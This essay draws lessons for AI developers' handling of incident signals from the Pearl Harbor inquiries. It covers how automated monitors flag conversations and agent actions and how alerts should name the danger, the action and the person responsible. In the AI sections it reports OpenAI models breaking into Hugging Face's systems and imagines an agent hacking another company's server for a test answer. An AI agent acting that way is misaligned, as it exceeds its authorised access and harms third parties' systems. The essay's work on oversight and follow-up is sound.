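# Warnings received but not acted on: the Pearl Harbor inquiries and AI incident signals

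## The attack, the inquiries and the comparison with AI developers

Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, was the main American naval base in the Pacific when Japan attacked it from the air on 7 December 1941. The two countries were still at peace, and Japanese envoys were still in talks with the American government in Washington. Nine official inquiries examined the disaster between 1941 and 1946. The last and fullest, by a joint committee of Congress, concluded that the commanders in Hawaii had received warnings but had not used them properly, and that officers in Washington had failed to pass on important information. A warning is a message or observation that gives its receiver reason to expect harm and time to do something about it. Readiness means having defences manned and set against the harm that actually comes, and Hawaii lacked it.

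Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now receive warnings, through alerts or from worried employees, that somebody may be using an AI system to plan harm or that the system may be doing something nobody asked it to do. Few organisations have left as full a public account of mishandled warnings as the American forces of 1941. *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the Pearl Harbor Working Group's online edition of the congressional record, gives the record's length as 25,000 pages.

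### The attack and the commanders

The first bombs fell at 7:55 on a Sunday morning. According to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), more than 300 aircraft from six carriers struck Oahu and the fleet, and in less than two hours they destroyed or badly damaged eight battleships, three light cruisers, four other vessels and 188 aircraft. Japan lost 29 aircraft, five midget submarines and fewer than 100 men. Torpedoes that the Japanese had adapted to shallow water did most of the damage to the ships. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, 1,177 of whom lie in the wreck of the battleship Arizona, and wounded 1,178, according to the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review by Under Secretary Edwin Dorn (the Dorn report). The committee's casualty total was slightly lower, at 3,435.

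American forces in Hawaii were ready that morning for saboteurs and submarines, but not for an air attack. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Commission Appointed by the President* (1942) recounts that the Army had ordered the lowest of its three alerts. That alert assumed no threat from outside the islands, so the Army's aircraft were bunched together where guards could watch them and needed four hours' notice to fly. A Navy patrol plane and the destroyer Ward sank a submarine off the harbour more than an hour before the bombs fell. The watch officer ashore had the news by 7:12, but no general alert followed. At about 7:02 an Army radar operator picked up a large flight of aircraft about 130 miles out. The inexperienced lieutenant who took his report assumed the aircraft were American. Ships' guns were firing within five minutes of the first bombs, but the Army's anti-aircraft batteries did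 not engage the first wave and, by the Department of Defense's count, only four Army fighters got into the air.

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army's Hawaiian Department, whose chief task was to protect that fleet while it was in harbour. Both took up their posts in February 1941. Their superiors in Washington were Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff. The Army and the Navy were separate departments at the time, and only the president had authority over both. Kimmel received a dispatch from Stark on 27 November with the words "war warning" in its first sentence, and Short received a message from the Army the same day. Much of the later argument was about what else officials in Washington knew.

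### Magic

Magic was the American name for intelligence from decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. According to NSA's *Doing It Until We Got It Right* (2023), a short history from the American codebreaking agency, cryptologists had been reading Tokyo's most sensitive diplomatic traffic since September 1940 and kept President Franklin Roosevelt informed of each change in Japanese policy. Magic could not reveal the Japanese military's plans, because those were sent in naval codes that the Americans had largely failed to break.

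Even a message that Washington could decode might take weeks to translate. On 15 November Tokyo told Honolulu to report on the ships in harbour twice a week, but the Navy Department did not have a translation until 3 December. A secret addendum in the Joint Committee's *Report of Navy Court of Inquiry* (1946) lists this message among several about ships at Pearl Harbor. Kimmel knew of none of them. Washington was short of codebreakers and linguists, and it gave diplomatic traffic priority over military traffic.

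Japan was still using the same diplomatic codes in 1944, so the wartime inquiries could not discuss Magic in public, and some had little access to it. This could leave serious gaps in the published record. The commission that reported to Roosevelt in January 1942 regretted that investigators in Hawaii had been unable to read the Japanese consul's messages, whose contents, it wrote, "might have furnished valuable information". But the Navy Department had translated some of them before the attack.

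### Nine inquiries and a review

Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, left for Hawaii the day after the attack. His *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* called the raid a complete surprise and attributed its success to a lack of readiness in both services. Kimmel and Short lost their commands two days after he delivered it. Roosevelt then appointed a commission of four senior officers under Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts. The commission heard 127 witnesses in five weeks.

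No further inquiry opened for two years. In February 1944 Knox sent Admiral Thomas Hart to record the testimony of naval witnesses who might be killed or become unreachable during the war. Kimmel wanted a court martial to clear his name, and his lawyer pressed the case in Congress, which ordered both services to investigate in June 1944. The Army set up a board of three generals, and the Navy set up a court of three retired admirals. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then had Major Henry Clausen collect more testimony, and James Forrestal, who had succeeded Knox, gave Admiral Kent Hewitt the same job for the Navy. Colonel Carter Clarke, on spoken orders from Marshall, examined how the Army had handled Magic. Congress waited until the war ended to hold its own inquiry. Half a century later, Dorn's review addressed the narrower question of whether to posthumously restore Kimmel and Short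 to the ranks they had held in Hawaii.

In the table, the dates from Roberts to Hewitt follow *Prior Investigations Concerning the Pearl Harbor Attack*, an appendix to the joint committee's report.

| Inquiry | Dates | Access to Magic | Whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox | 9–14 December 1941 | Knew of intercepts | Both services in Hawaii, for unreadiness |
| Roberts Commission | 18 December 1941 – 23 January 1942 | Partial, without details | Kimmel and Short |
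| Hart | 12 February – 15 June 1944 | Not in its orders | Nobody; it preserved testimony |
| Army Pearl Harbor Board | 20 July – 20 October 1944 | In its last week only | Short, Marshall, General Gerow, Secretary of State Hull |
| Navy Court of Inquiry | 24 July – 19 October 1944 | Full, in secret | Stark; it cleared Kimmel |
| Clarke | 14–16 September 1944; 13 July – 4 August 1945 | Full; Magic was its subject | Nobody; it took testimony on the handling of messages |
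| Clausen | 23 November 1944 – 12 September 1945 | Yes; it supplemented the Army Board's evidence | Nobody; it gathered testimony for Stimson |
| Hewitt | 14 May – 11 July 1945 | Yes, through the Navy Court's record | Forrestal, after reading it, faulted Stark and Kimmel |
| Joint Congressional Committee | 15 November 1945 – 23 May 1946 (report 20 July) | Full and public | Hawaiian commanders and both departments in Washington |
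| Dorn report | December 1995 | Full | Many people, with Kimmel and Short still accountable |

### Where the verdicts conflict

The Roberts Commission cleared the senior officials in Washington, finding that the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy, as well as Marshall and Stark, had each fulfilled their obligations. Its harshest criticism was of the commanders in Hawaii. It held that Kimmel and Short had each committed a "dereliction of duty" by failing to confer with the other about the meaning of the warnings.

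In October 1944 the Navy Court of Inquiry came close to reversing this. Roberts had condemned the relationship between the two men, but the court found them friendly and cooperative, and each well enough informed of the other's measures. It judged Kimmel's decisions sound given what he knew. It found that Stark had "failed to display the sound judgment expected of him" because he had not sent Kimmel important information in the last days before the attack. The court then declared that nobody in the Navy had incurred serious blame, which is hard to reconcile with its criticism of Stark. Admiral Ernest King, who had succeeded Stark as Chief of Naval Operations, rejected the conclusion. He thought both Stark and Kimmel had lacked the superior judgment their rank required, and Forrestal agreed in August 1945.

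The Army Pearl Harbor Board blamed the Army's own leaders as well as Short. In its top-secret report, which the Joint Committee (1946) later printed, the board reasoned that the War Department could have given Short the intelligence or, if it was too secret to send, ordered him onto full alert, but had done neither. It faulted Marshall and also Leonard Gerow, the head of the Army's War Plans Division, who had opposed any further warning to the overseas commands when news came on 3 December that Japan was destroying its codes. The board also placed some of the blame on Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State. It thought his note to Japan of 26 November had hastened the attack when, as Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* put it, the services were "desperately playing for time". President Harry Truman, who released the findings in August 1945, called the criticism of Marshall entirely unjustified, according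 to a contemporary newspaper account, *Disaster of 1941*.

Eight of the ten members of the joint committee signed a majority report that softened the charge against the Hawaiian commands to "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty". The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* extends that phrase to the intelligence and planning staffs in Washington, but the conclusion itself names only the Hawaiian commands. The wording mattered more to Kimmel's and Short's reputations than to their legal position. "Dereliction of duty" was a harsh rebuke but not then a court-martial offence. "Culpable inefficiency" was one, and the inquiries avoided that term or, in King's case, expressly rejected it. The two dissenting senators, Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson, also held Kimmel and Short culpable, and added Roosevelt to those at fault.

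Access to Magic accounts for part of this disagreement. The Roberts Commission saw little of it and blamed only the commanders in Hawaii, while the inquiries that saw more also blamed officials in Washington. The pattern has exceptions. Knox knew of the intercepts in December 1941 and told the president that neither commander had known what they contained. The Army Board heard about Magic only in its final week and still censured Marshall, which the NSA history describes as surprising. The joint committee had everything the Navy Court had seen but did not clear Kimmel. Institutional loyalty may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Navy Court's three retired admirals, who had orders to judge only naval personnel, found that defending the base had been the Army's direct responsibility.

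The inquiries also disagreed about whether better use of the warnings would have changed much. The Navy Court thought the attack was unpreventable and that fully manned guns would have reduced the damage to the ships only slightly. The Roberts Commission thought the forces in Hawaii were sufficient to frustrate a surprise air attack or greatly weaken it, and the joint committee thought they could at least have greatly reduced its effects. The Department of Defense concluded in 1995 that probably nobody could have stopped the raid, but that better preparation would have reduced the losses. This middle position seems to fit the evidence best. The court's view is plausible for the ships, since nobody on the American side knew of the torpedoes that did most of the harm. It is much less plausible for the airfields, where the anti-sabotage alert had left aircraft in rows and fighters hours from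 take-off. The court itself granted that naval patrol planes might have survived if they had been in the air.

Nearly all of this quarrel is about how to divide the blame. The inquiries differed much less on the underlying events. Officials in Washington had intelligence that the commanders in Hawaii never saw, the commanders read the warnings they did receive as pointing elsewhere, and nobody checked whether those warnings had produced a defence against air attack. An AI company might learn more from these events than from the verdicts on individuals.

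### How signals reach an AI developer

An AI incident signal is an alert, log entry, user report or staff concern suggesting that somebody is misusing an AI system or that the system is misbehaving. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are well placed to receive these signals because people mostly use their models over the internet, through computers that the developer operates or rents. The developer can often examine what a user typed and what the model did in response. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer gets far less of this information.

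Automated monitors, many of them AI models themselves, usually make the first selection. They score conversations for signs of trouble, such as threats of violence or work on a weapon, and raise an alert when the score passes a set level. When the model is an AI agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, monitors can also inspect the commands it ran, the files it opened and the outside machines it contacted. There is far too much material for people to read in full, so the alert level largely determines what any employee will see. A high level spares reviewers from an unmanageable amount of harmless material but may keep them from ever seeing the one conversation that mattered.

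A staff reviewer then opens the alert, reads the conversation around it, and may dismiss it, warn or ban the user, or escalate it to someone with the authority to act on it. Employees also notice things that no monitor flagged. An engineer may find an odd entry in an experiment's log, or a tester may feel that a new model is behaving strangely without being able to point to a failed test.

Other signals come from outside the company. Users complain through the product or by email about their own experience or a relative's. Independent researchers probe released models for weaknesses and report what they find to the developer. When an agent enters someone else's computer system, the owner may detect the intrusion before the developer does, but only after the harm has started.

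The distinction between signals of misuse and signals of misbehaviour is important. Misuse is harmful use of an AI system by a person, such as a criminal directing an agent to break into a bank's network. Misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system that nobody instructed it to take. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to solve a test problem, and the agent might break into another company's server to get the answer. Some incidents involve both, as when a user asks for something harmful and the agent goes well beyond the request.

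Misuse and misbehaviour present a developer with different decisions. Evidence of misuse concerns a customer, whose words may be fantasy, fiction or a real plan, and the strongest response, calling the police, exposes a private conversation. Officials in Washington were in a similar position in 1941, when they had to infer Japan's intentions from messages not meant for them. Evidence of misbehaviour concerns the developer's own system, which the developer can examine and, in most cases, switch off, a situation with no counterpart in the events of 1941.

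OpenAI has had a prominent case of each. In 2025 the company had to decide what to do about the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The Pearl Harbor inquiries found failures, above all divided responsibility and secrecy that kept intelligence from the people who needed it. Do the same failures occur when AI developers receive early signs of misuse or misbehaviour? And how much can companies that must act before they know the outcome learn from a single military disaster that investigators examined only in hindsight?

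## Information, warnings and orders: what Hawaii was told

Marshall and Stark both thought they had sent enough to put the commanders in Hawaii on guard, and Short thought he had done what Washington asked. Both beliefs were possible because the messages mixed information, warnings and orders. Information is a fact, for example that Japanese consulates are burning their codes. A warning adds a danger, in this case that war may be days away. An order states an action, such as manning the anti-aircraft guns by nightfall. A commander may have plenty of information but no warning, or a clear warning but no idea what his superiors want him to do.

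The War Department's cable to Short on 26 November 1941 was far more precise than its message the next day about the defence of Hawaii. The cable concerned two B-24 bombers that were to photograph Jaluit, a Japanese-held island. The department listed what the crews should look for, down to barracks and submarines, and told Short to make sure that both aircraft had full ammunition before they left Honolulu. The Army Pearl Harbor Board reprinted the cable in its report, which is available on ibiblio, an online archive.

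A warning that war is near also differs from a warning that an enemy will strike a particular place. On 25 November, according to Stimson's diary, Roosevelt told his advisers that Japan might attack as early as the following Monday. Washington warned Hawaii of the general danger of war but never of an attack on Hawaii itself, because hardly anyone in Washington expected one.

### The forecasts of early 1941

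American leaders had foreseen such an attack well before it came. On 24 January 1941 Knox sent Stimson a list of dangers, ranked by importance and probability, that began with aerial bombing, aerial torpedo attack and sabotage. Marshall wrote to Short on 7 February that the "real perils" were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. On 18 February Kimmel told Stark that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor by submarine, aircraft or both was possible.

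The most detailed forecast came in March from Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's air force in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Navy aircraft assigned to defend the base. Their joint estimate treated air attack as the main threat to the islands. A general on the Army Board later said that it "anticipated just exactly what happened".

After the attack, most of these men testified that it had surprised them. Martin said he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short had. Kimmel said no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. The board compared this testimony with the earlier letters and concluded that the responsible officials, from Washington to Hawaii, had all expected an air attack until it happened.

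That conclusion is too strong, because an officer can rank air attack as the worst danger in a future war without expecting one next week. There is also good evidence that fear of one had faded by the autumn. ibiblio's *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the Army's official history, reports that the danger of a carrier raid "all but ceased to be a matter of immediate concern" as war drew closer, while fear of sabotage grew. The American government had decided in July to try to defend the Philippines, and much of the planning in Hawaii now concerned moving aircraft westward.

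On the morning of 27 November, before either of that day's messages arrived, Kimmel and Short met to discuss sending about half of the Army's effective fighters on Oahu to Midway and Wake. Kimmel asked his war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, what the chances were of a surprise raid on Oahu. McMorris answered "none", and nobody present challenged him. The forecasts of early 1941 were right about the place and method of attack but could not include a date, so they were useful only if someone later recognised that an attack was imminent.

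### The Navy's "war warning"

Hawaii had already received several warnings of war that autumn. On 16 October, after the Japanese cabinet resigned, Stark told Kimmel that Japan might attack the United States and asked him to take "due precautions". The Army staff in Washington thought the Navy was too alarmed, and the War Department told Short that no abrupt change in Japanese policy appeared imminent. On 24 November Stark warned of a possible surprise move "in any direction", including an attack on the Philippines or Guam.

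Stark's dispatch of 27 November was much stronger, and gave a clear enough warning that war was near. The copy in the records of the Hart Inquiry shows that he sent it for action to Kimmel and to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet. Stark opened with "This despatch is to be considered a war warning", then told them that negotiations had ceased and that "an aggressive move by Japan is expected within the next few days".

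In the next sentence, Stark inferred from the equipment of Japanese troops and the organisation of their naval forces that Japan would land troops in the Philippines, in Thailand, on the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land that leads to Malaya) or possibly in Borneo. These were reasonable inferences, and Japan did attack in South-East Asia. But an admiral in Hawaii could read the sentence as meaning that the first attack would come thousands of miles from his fleet.

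Stark then ordered both admirals to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment" in preparation for their tasks under WPL 46, the Navy's war plan. He left them to decide what was appropriate. Kimmel's only new local precaution was a careful surface patrol against submarines. He had about fifty long-range patrol planes that could have begun searching the ocean around Oahu, but he chose to prepare them for war operations instead of using them up in what he called "partial and ineffective peace-time searches". Three were in the air when the Japanese arrived.

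Stark ended the dispatch by saying he had told the naval districts on the American mainland, Guam and Samoa to take measures against sabotage. The National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018) includes this sentence in its text of the dispatch. The Army's historians thought the sentence might have weakened the dispatch's opening, because it implied that even Guam, much nearer to Japan than Hawaii, faced little threat worse than sabotage. Stark did not ask either admiral to report his response.

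### The Army's "Do-or-Don't" message

The War Department drafted its own message of 27 November as a warning to General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines. Marshall was away at manoeuvres in North Carolina, so Stimson oversaw the work. He went over the text with Gerow and Stark, and telephoned Hull to ask how the negotiations stood. In his diary he called the result "the final alert", meant to put MacArthur on the lookout for any attack. Slightly altered versions went to the Army commanders in Hawaii, Panama and the western United States.

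The table sets out Short's version clause by clause, with difficulties drawn from the Army Board and the Army's official history.

| What the War Department told Short | Kind of statement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with Japan appeared to be over, with only the barest chance that they would resume | Information | An earlier draft had stated flatly that the talks were over |
| Japan's next move was unpredictable, but hostile action was possible at any moment | Warning | No place or form of attack; at odds with the Navy's forecast of a landing in South-East Asia |
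| If war was unavoidable, Japan should commit the first overt act | Restriction | Encouraged caution |
| This policy should not lead him to jeopardise his defence | Permission | Left him to balance it against the restriction |
| Before any hostile action, he was to undertake the reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary | Order | No minimum; Short regarded long-distance reconnaissance as the Navy's job |
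| He must not alarm civilians or disclose intent | Restriction | People on Oahu could see almost anything the Army did |
| He was to report the measures taken | Order | He complied, but nobody questioned his answer |
| If war came, he was to carry out his part of the war plan | Conditional order | Applied only after hostilities began |
| Only the minimum of essential officers should know | Restriction | Short may have told too few of his subordinates |

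The phrase "Do-or-Don't" appears in the board's account of Gerow's answers about these conflicting instructions. The joint committee later used a similar phrase, "Do-Don't", as a heading in its report (U.S. Senate edition). Gerow testified that nobody had discussed the ambiguity during drafting.

Most of the qualifications had a sensible purpose. Roosevelt wanted Japan to strike first if there had to be a war, and the War Plans Division added the clause about defence so that this policy would not restrict Short. But the instruction not to alarm civilians, which was not in MacArthur's version, suited Hawaii badly. General Charles Herron, Short's predecessor in Hawaii, called the place "a goldfish bowl". The board suspected that the message was confusing because so many people had worked on it.

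Marshall testified in December 1945 that Short had been given "a definite alert order", according to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Gen. Marshall’s Evidence*. He added that you expect a high officer to carry out a command. The Army Board also read the reconnaissance clause as an order. It considered Short bound to prepare for the worst even though Washington had told him too little.

Yet the message does not contain the word "alert", and a commander told to take the measures he thinks necessary can comply by taking very few. The War Department could have been more specific, since Marshall had examined an earlier version of Short's procedure, with its three levels of alert, and had written to him about it in October. Leaving the details to the commander on the spot is normal military practice, but it works best when he knows as much about the danger as his superiors do. Short correctly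 assumed that his superiors knew far more than he did about relations with Japan.

### Three alerts and a short reply

Short's procedure of 5 November defined each alert by the threat it was meant to meet:

- Alert No. 1, the one in force on 7 December, was against sabotage and internal unrest.
- Alert No. 2 assumed a threat of bombardment from the air or the sea, and required all coastal and air defences, including anti-aircraft guns, to be ready for action.
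- Alert No. 3 assumed a threat of invasion as well, and sent all Army defenders to their battle positions.

Short ordered Alert No. 1 within an hour of receiving the War Department's message, after consulting only his chief of staff. The two infantry divisions put 30 officers and 1,012 men on guard and patrol. His one addition to the procedure was to have the Army's new radar sets operate from four to seven each morning. Earlier studies had identified those hours as the most likely for a carrier strike. The radar contact of 7 December came two minutes after that period ended.

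When investigators first questioned him, Short said he made his choice because he feared sabotage most, he had no information about a danger of external attack, and either of the higher alerts would have made orderly training impossible. He later told the Army Board that a higher alert would also have interfered with ferrying bombers to the Philippines. Washington was sending bombers through Hawaii without ammunition, which reassured him.

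Short's fear of sabotage was widely shared. Marshall testified soon after the attack that he had "fully anticipated a terrific effort to cripple everything out there by sabotage". But Short's claim that Washington had directed his attention to sabotage does not fit the timing. The War Department had cut a warning about subversion from its main message and sent it separately, and Short chose Alert No. 1 before he saw it. Washington's emphasis on sabotage therefore helps explain why he kept to that alert for the next ten days, but not why he chose it. The separate message also mentioned possible hostilities. The board criticized Short because he "had two threats: he only took measures as to one".

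Short's reply to Marshall read, in full apart from a reference number: "Report department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." The reply did not mention the reconnaissance that the War Department had directed him to undertake. He later explained the omission by saying that whoever wrote the order must not have known about the agreement that gave long-distance reconnaissance to the Navy, but he never told Washington that he thought it had made a mistake.

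Stimson wrote "Noted" on the reply with his initials, Gerow initialled it for the War Plans Division, and it was rubber-stamped "Noted - Chief of Staff". Marshall's own initials were missing. He told the board that he normally initialled such messages and presumed he had seen this one, but did not remember it. He pointed out that it had been filed behind MacArthur's reply, which he had initialled. The board thought he might have initialled only the top sheet, though it admitted that this was speculation.

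The commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast had received similar messages, and all of them reported stronger measures than Short did. Anyone who compared the four replies could have seen that Short's was inadequate, even without secret intelligence. But War Department officials assumed that he was also taking the other necessary steps, even though he had not listed any.

The next messages made the misunderstanding worse. On 28 November the War Department told Short to take all precautions against subversive activities. He took this for a response to his report and replied with a long description of his anti-sabotage measures, which reached Marshall's office on 1 December. The department did not comment on this report either. Short told the board that the silence had left him "a hundred percent convinced" that Washington agreed with him. He had an obvious interest in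 saying so by then, but his account is consistent with the record, since the board found no message to him that objected in any way to what he was doing.

The board held that the War Department, having asked for a report, shared responsibility if it did not then direct Short to do more. Half a century later, the Department of Defense included "lack of follow-up" among the failings that preceded the attack. In his 1945 testimony, Marshall accepted responsibility for the General Staff's part. He had sent Short an explicit instruction to "be on alert" on the morning of 7 December, but it reached Short's headquarters hours after the attack.

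### Two earlier alerts

The War Department had sent Hawaii a much plainer instruction in June 1940, when Herron was still in command. He was to alert his complete defensive organisation immediately against a possible raid from across the Pacific, and to maintain the alert until further orders. The department was worried about public alarm then too, so it suggested that he present the alert as manoeuvres. Herron put his whole command on alert and kept it there for weeks, but no attack came.

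Herron did not have to infer which threat his superiors had in mind from the state of diplomacy, or guess whether guarding against saboteurs would satisfy them. The episode is good evidence that the Hawaiian command could respond to a plain order. It does not show how well the same defences would have performed against six carriers, or how long the command could have stayed on full alert before its training suffered.

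Short's conduct in July 1941 complicates the comparison. Shortly before the United States imposed new economic sanctions on Japan, the War Department told him that it expected no immediate military retaliation but that he should take "appropriate precautionary measures". This warning was vaguer and milder than November's, but the Army's official history recounts that Short ordered a full alert, which his chief of staff explained to the local press as "a ten-day maneuver period". He called it off after several days but left guards on important installations.

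Poor wording therefore cannot fully explain why Short chose Alert No. 1. By November he had bombers to prepare for the Philippines and a training programme he did not want to interrupt, and he had just heard a naval planner say there was no chance of a raid. A plain order would have set the alert level without requiring him to weigh any of this correctly.

### A test for warnings

These cases suggest asking whether any warning names the danger, the action required and the person who must act, and whether the sender checks the reply.

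Stark warned of war but pointed to South-East Asia, left the action to Kimmel's judgement and did not ask for a reply. The War Department's message to Short specified neither a form of attack nor a minimum defence. The first task it mentioned was reconnaissance, which Short thought was somebody else's job. The department did ask for a reply, but several people marked Short's reply as noted without acting on it. The order of June 1940 warned of a raid, required a complete alert and named Herron as the man responsible.

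A sender can meet the test without predicting the future. In November 1941 Washington did not know that Japan would strike Pearl Harbor, but it could still have ordered Alert No. 2 or No. 3. A warning that fails the test is still worth sending. An employee with only a vague worry about an AI system should report it, and whoever receives the report can work out what the danger might be and who should deal with it.

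The test is easy to apply to a monitoring alert at an AI developer. Suppose a monitor records an AI agent contacting an unfamiliar outside server and posts the server's address, with a risk score, to a channel that forty engineers can read. At this point the alert is only information. It becomes a warning if it also states that the agent may be trying to break into a computer the company does not own. It becomes an order if it tells the engineer on duty, by name, to suspend the agent and cut off its network access within ten minutes.

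Someone must then check the reply against the request. If the engineer replies that the user's instructions were harmless, that addresses misuse but not misbehaviour, because the agent may have gone beyond its instructions. Like Short's telegram, the reply would be accurate but would omit the most important measure. Software that marks the alert as resolved when any reply arrives would repeat the War Department's mistake. Unlike Marshall, the developer can program the monitor to suspend the agent automatically until a named person has examined what it did and decided to restart it.

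## Divided responsibility

Divided responsibility means that several people or units each hold part of a duty and none is answerable for the whole. Defending the fleet at Pearl Harbor required both the Navy and the Army. The Navy had to search the ocean for approaching carriers, and the Army had to use radar, fighters and guns to meet any aircraft that got through. Each commander could be satisfied with his own part while the defence as a whole did not work.

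Delegation differs from divided responsibility because one person remains answerable for the result. Marshall delegated the drafting of orders for the Pacific to Gerow's War Plans Division. According to *Transition Into War*, a chapter of the Army's official history, Marshall told the congressional inquiry that Gerow had a direct responsibility for this work but that he himself had full responsibility. The Department of Defense applied the same principle to Kimmel and Short in 1995, noting that a captain is accountable when his ship runs aground, whether or not he was on the bridge.

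Redundancy means that two units each do the whole job, as when two lookouts watch the same stretch of sea and either can sound the alarm. This is usually a safeguard, but it can become divided responsibility if each lookout starts to count on the other.

Plain negligence is failing to do what you know is your job. It often overlaps with divided responsibility, because someone who shares a duty can also neglect to check what his partner is doing. The Army's chief lawyer took this view of Short in a 1944 memorandum that the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack later printed. He called Short's reliance on the Navy an "untenable" excuse. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because replacing a negligent officer may solve the problem, but if nobody holds the whole duty, the replacement will face the same gap.

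### The Army and the Navy in Hawaii

The Navy took over long-distance air reconnaissance from the Army early in 1941, so Short depended on Kimmel's patrol planes for early warning of a carrier raid. He told investigators he had assumed that the Navy knew where the Japanese fleet was and would warn him in ample time. But Kimmel was not searching the ocean around Oahu, and Short apparently never asked him whether he was, even after the messages of 27 November. Carrier groups on their way to Wake and Midway did search some of the ocean to the west and south-west as part of their training, but the Japanese came from the north.

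Short's arrangements made sense only if the Navy warned him. The ammunition for his anti-aircraft guns was some distance from the batteries, and even a perfect response to the radar report of 7 December would have left most of his fighters on the ground. Only a patrol far out at sea could have given them the four hours' notice they needed.

Kimmel, in turn, supposed that the Army had alerted its radar, guns and fighters, but according to the Department of Defense he apparently never asked in detail about Short's plans. Each man accepted a risk that he thought the other had covered. A fully alert Army would have made it less dangerous for Kimmel to save his patrol planes for war, and Navy patrols would have reduced the danger of Short's four-hour notice.

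On 2 December Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers. Nobody had picked up their radio signals for more than two weeks. He did not tell Short. Short had based his defences on the belief that the Navy knew where the Japanese fleet was, and the news contradicted that belief. It would not have shown that the carriers were heading for Hawaii, since a silent carrier may be in port.

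The two commanders got on well, but the Department of Defense found that they thought it improper to ask about each other's professional business, and that this was apparently normal at the time. That may explain why they did not ask each other such basic questions when they met to discuss the danger of war. They had no common superior below the president and were supposed to defend Oahu by cooperating.

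They did have joint plans for doing so, but somebody had to put them into effect. One way was for the responsible commanders to agree to it. The Army Pearl Harbor Board faulted Short for neither reaching nor trying to reach such an agreement with the admirals, and for not finding out how effective the Navy's reconnaissance was. The Japanese may have been better informed. According to a newspaper summary of the Roberts Commission's report in Papers Past, they apparently knew that no distant air reconnaissance was taking place in any sector.

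### Intelligence and war plans in Washington

In the War Department, the intelligence division, known as G-2, interpreted information about Japan and passed it on, while the War Plans Division drafted the orders to Pacific commanders. An intelligence officer who became convinced that war was days away could therefore tell his superiors, but he could not order anyone in Hawaii to prepare.

The War Department's two messages to Hawaii on 27 November came from different divisions. War Plans drafted the main one, and G-2 sent a warning about subversion. Short's brief reply about sabotage looked like a sensible response to the second. *Transition Into War* recounts Gerow's later testimony that he had probably mistaken it for an answer to G-2. Short had cited the number of the War Plans message, so Gerow could have avoided the mistake.

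The reply ended up with Colonel Bundy, who ran the division's Plans Group. His group normally checked whether commanders had complied with Marshall's instructions, but its main job was planning, and no other unit in the division was mainly responsible for follow-up. Bundy died in a plane crash on his way to Hawaii just after the attack, so there is no clear evidence of how he interpreted the reply. Gerow told Congress that he had 48 officers to assist him and that he was responsible for any failure to query Short.

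Kimmel had worried about a similar division in the Navy from the start of his command. In February 1941 he wrote to Stark that he had heard that the Office of Naval Intelligence and the operations staff each thought the other was responsible for sending him secret information. He asked Stark to make clear which office was responsible. Stark answered in March that Naval Intelligence knew it had the duty.

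Kimmel had asked the right question ten months before the attack, and the answer he received was formally correct, but it did not settle who would judge what the information meant. Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who ran the Navy's war plans staff, had been taking over the job of estimating what an enemy would do next. In early December Commander Arthur McCollum, who headed the Far Eastern section of Naval Intelligence, drafted a long warning to the fleet and outlying stations, but higher naval authorities rejected it.

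### Bratton and Sadtler press for a warning

Colonel Rufus Bratton ran the Far Eastern section of G-2. According to the Army Board's top-secret report, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack printed, he learned on 3 December that the Japanese were destroying their codes and code machines. G-2 took this to mean immediate war. Bratton talked at length with his chief, General Sherman Miles, and with Gerow. Gerow opposed any further warning, and Miles felt he could not override him.

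Bratton then consulted McCollum, who agreed that the commanders needed another warning. Since Bratton could not send one, he worked around the refusal by persuading Miles to have G-2 telegraph Short's intelligence officer, Colonel Kendall Fielder. The telegram instructed Fielder to see Commander Joseph Rochefort, the Navy codebreaker in Hawaii, who was thought to have the same information. It was dated 5 December and did not mention that war was imminent, and the board called it "apparently innocuous". Fielder testified that he never received it, although Bratton and another officer said their records showed it had been sent.

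The other officer was Colonel Otis Sadtler of the Army Signal Corps. By Sadtler's account, Admiral Leigh Noyes, the Navy's head of communications, telephoned him on the morning of 5 December and said, "Sadtler, the message is in!" Noyes meant the "winds" message. Tokyo had told its diplomats that certain phrases in a weather broadcast would signal a break with the United States, Britain or Russia, and American stations were listening for them. Noyes could not say which country the message concerned. Miles sent Sadtler back for the exact wording, but Noyes said he was too busy and would attend to it later.

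Sadtler went to Gerow anyway and suggested a message to Hawaii. Gerow told him that Hawaii had plenty of information. Sadtler then tried Colonel Walter Bedell Smith, the secretary of the General Staff, who controlled access to Marshall. When Smith learned that both G-2 and War Plans had already heard the suggestion, he declined to discuss it further. His reaction is understandable, but he treated one officer's refusal, and another's deference to it, as a reason not to take the question to Marshall, who could decide it.

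On the evening of 6 December the Navy finished decoding the first thirteen parts of a fourteen-part Japanese message that rejected the American proposals. Bratton told the board that by 10:30 that night he had delivered copies to Smith for Marshall, to Miles, to Gerow's executive officer and to the State Department. A Navy courier took copies to the White House and several admirals, but nobody sent Hawaii a warning that night.

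The last part arrived the next morning with an instruction to deliver the whole message at 1 p.m. Washington time. Bratton telephoned Marshall's quarters at nine, found he was out riding, and had someone sent to look for him. Marshall reached his office at 11:25 and wrote the final warning to Short. Stark said he was not sending a separate warning, but asked Marshall to have Short inform the Navy in Hawaii.

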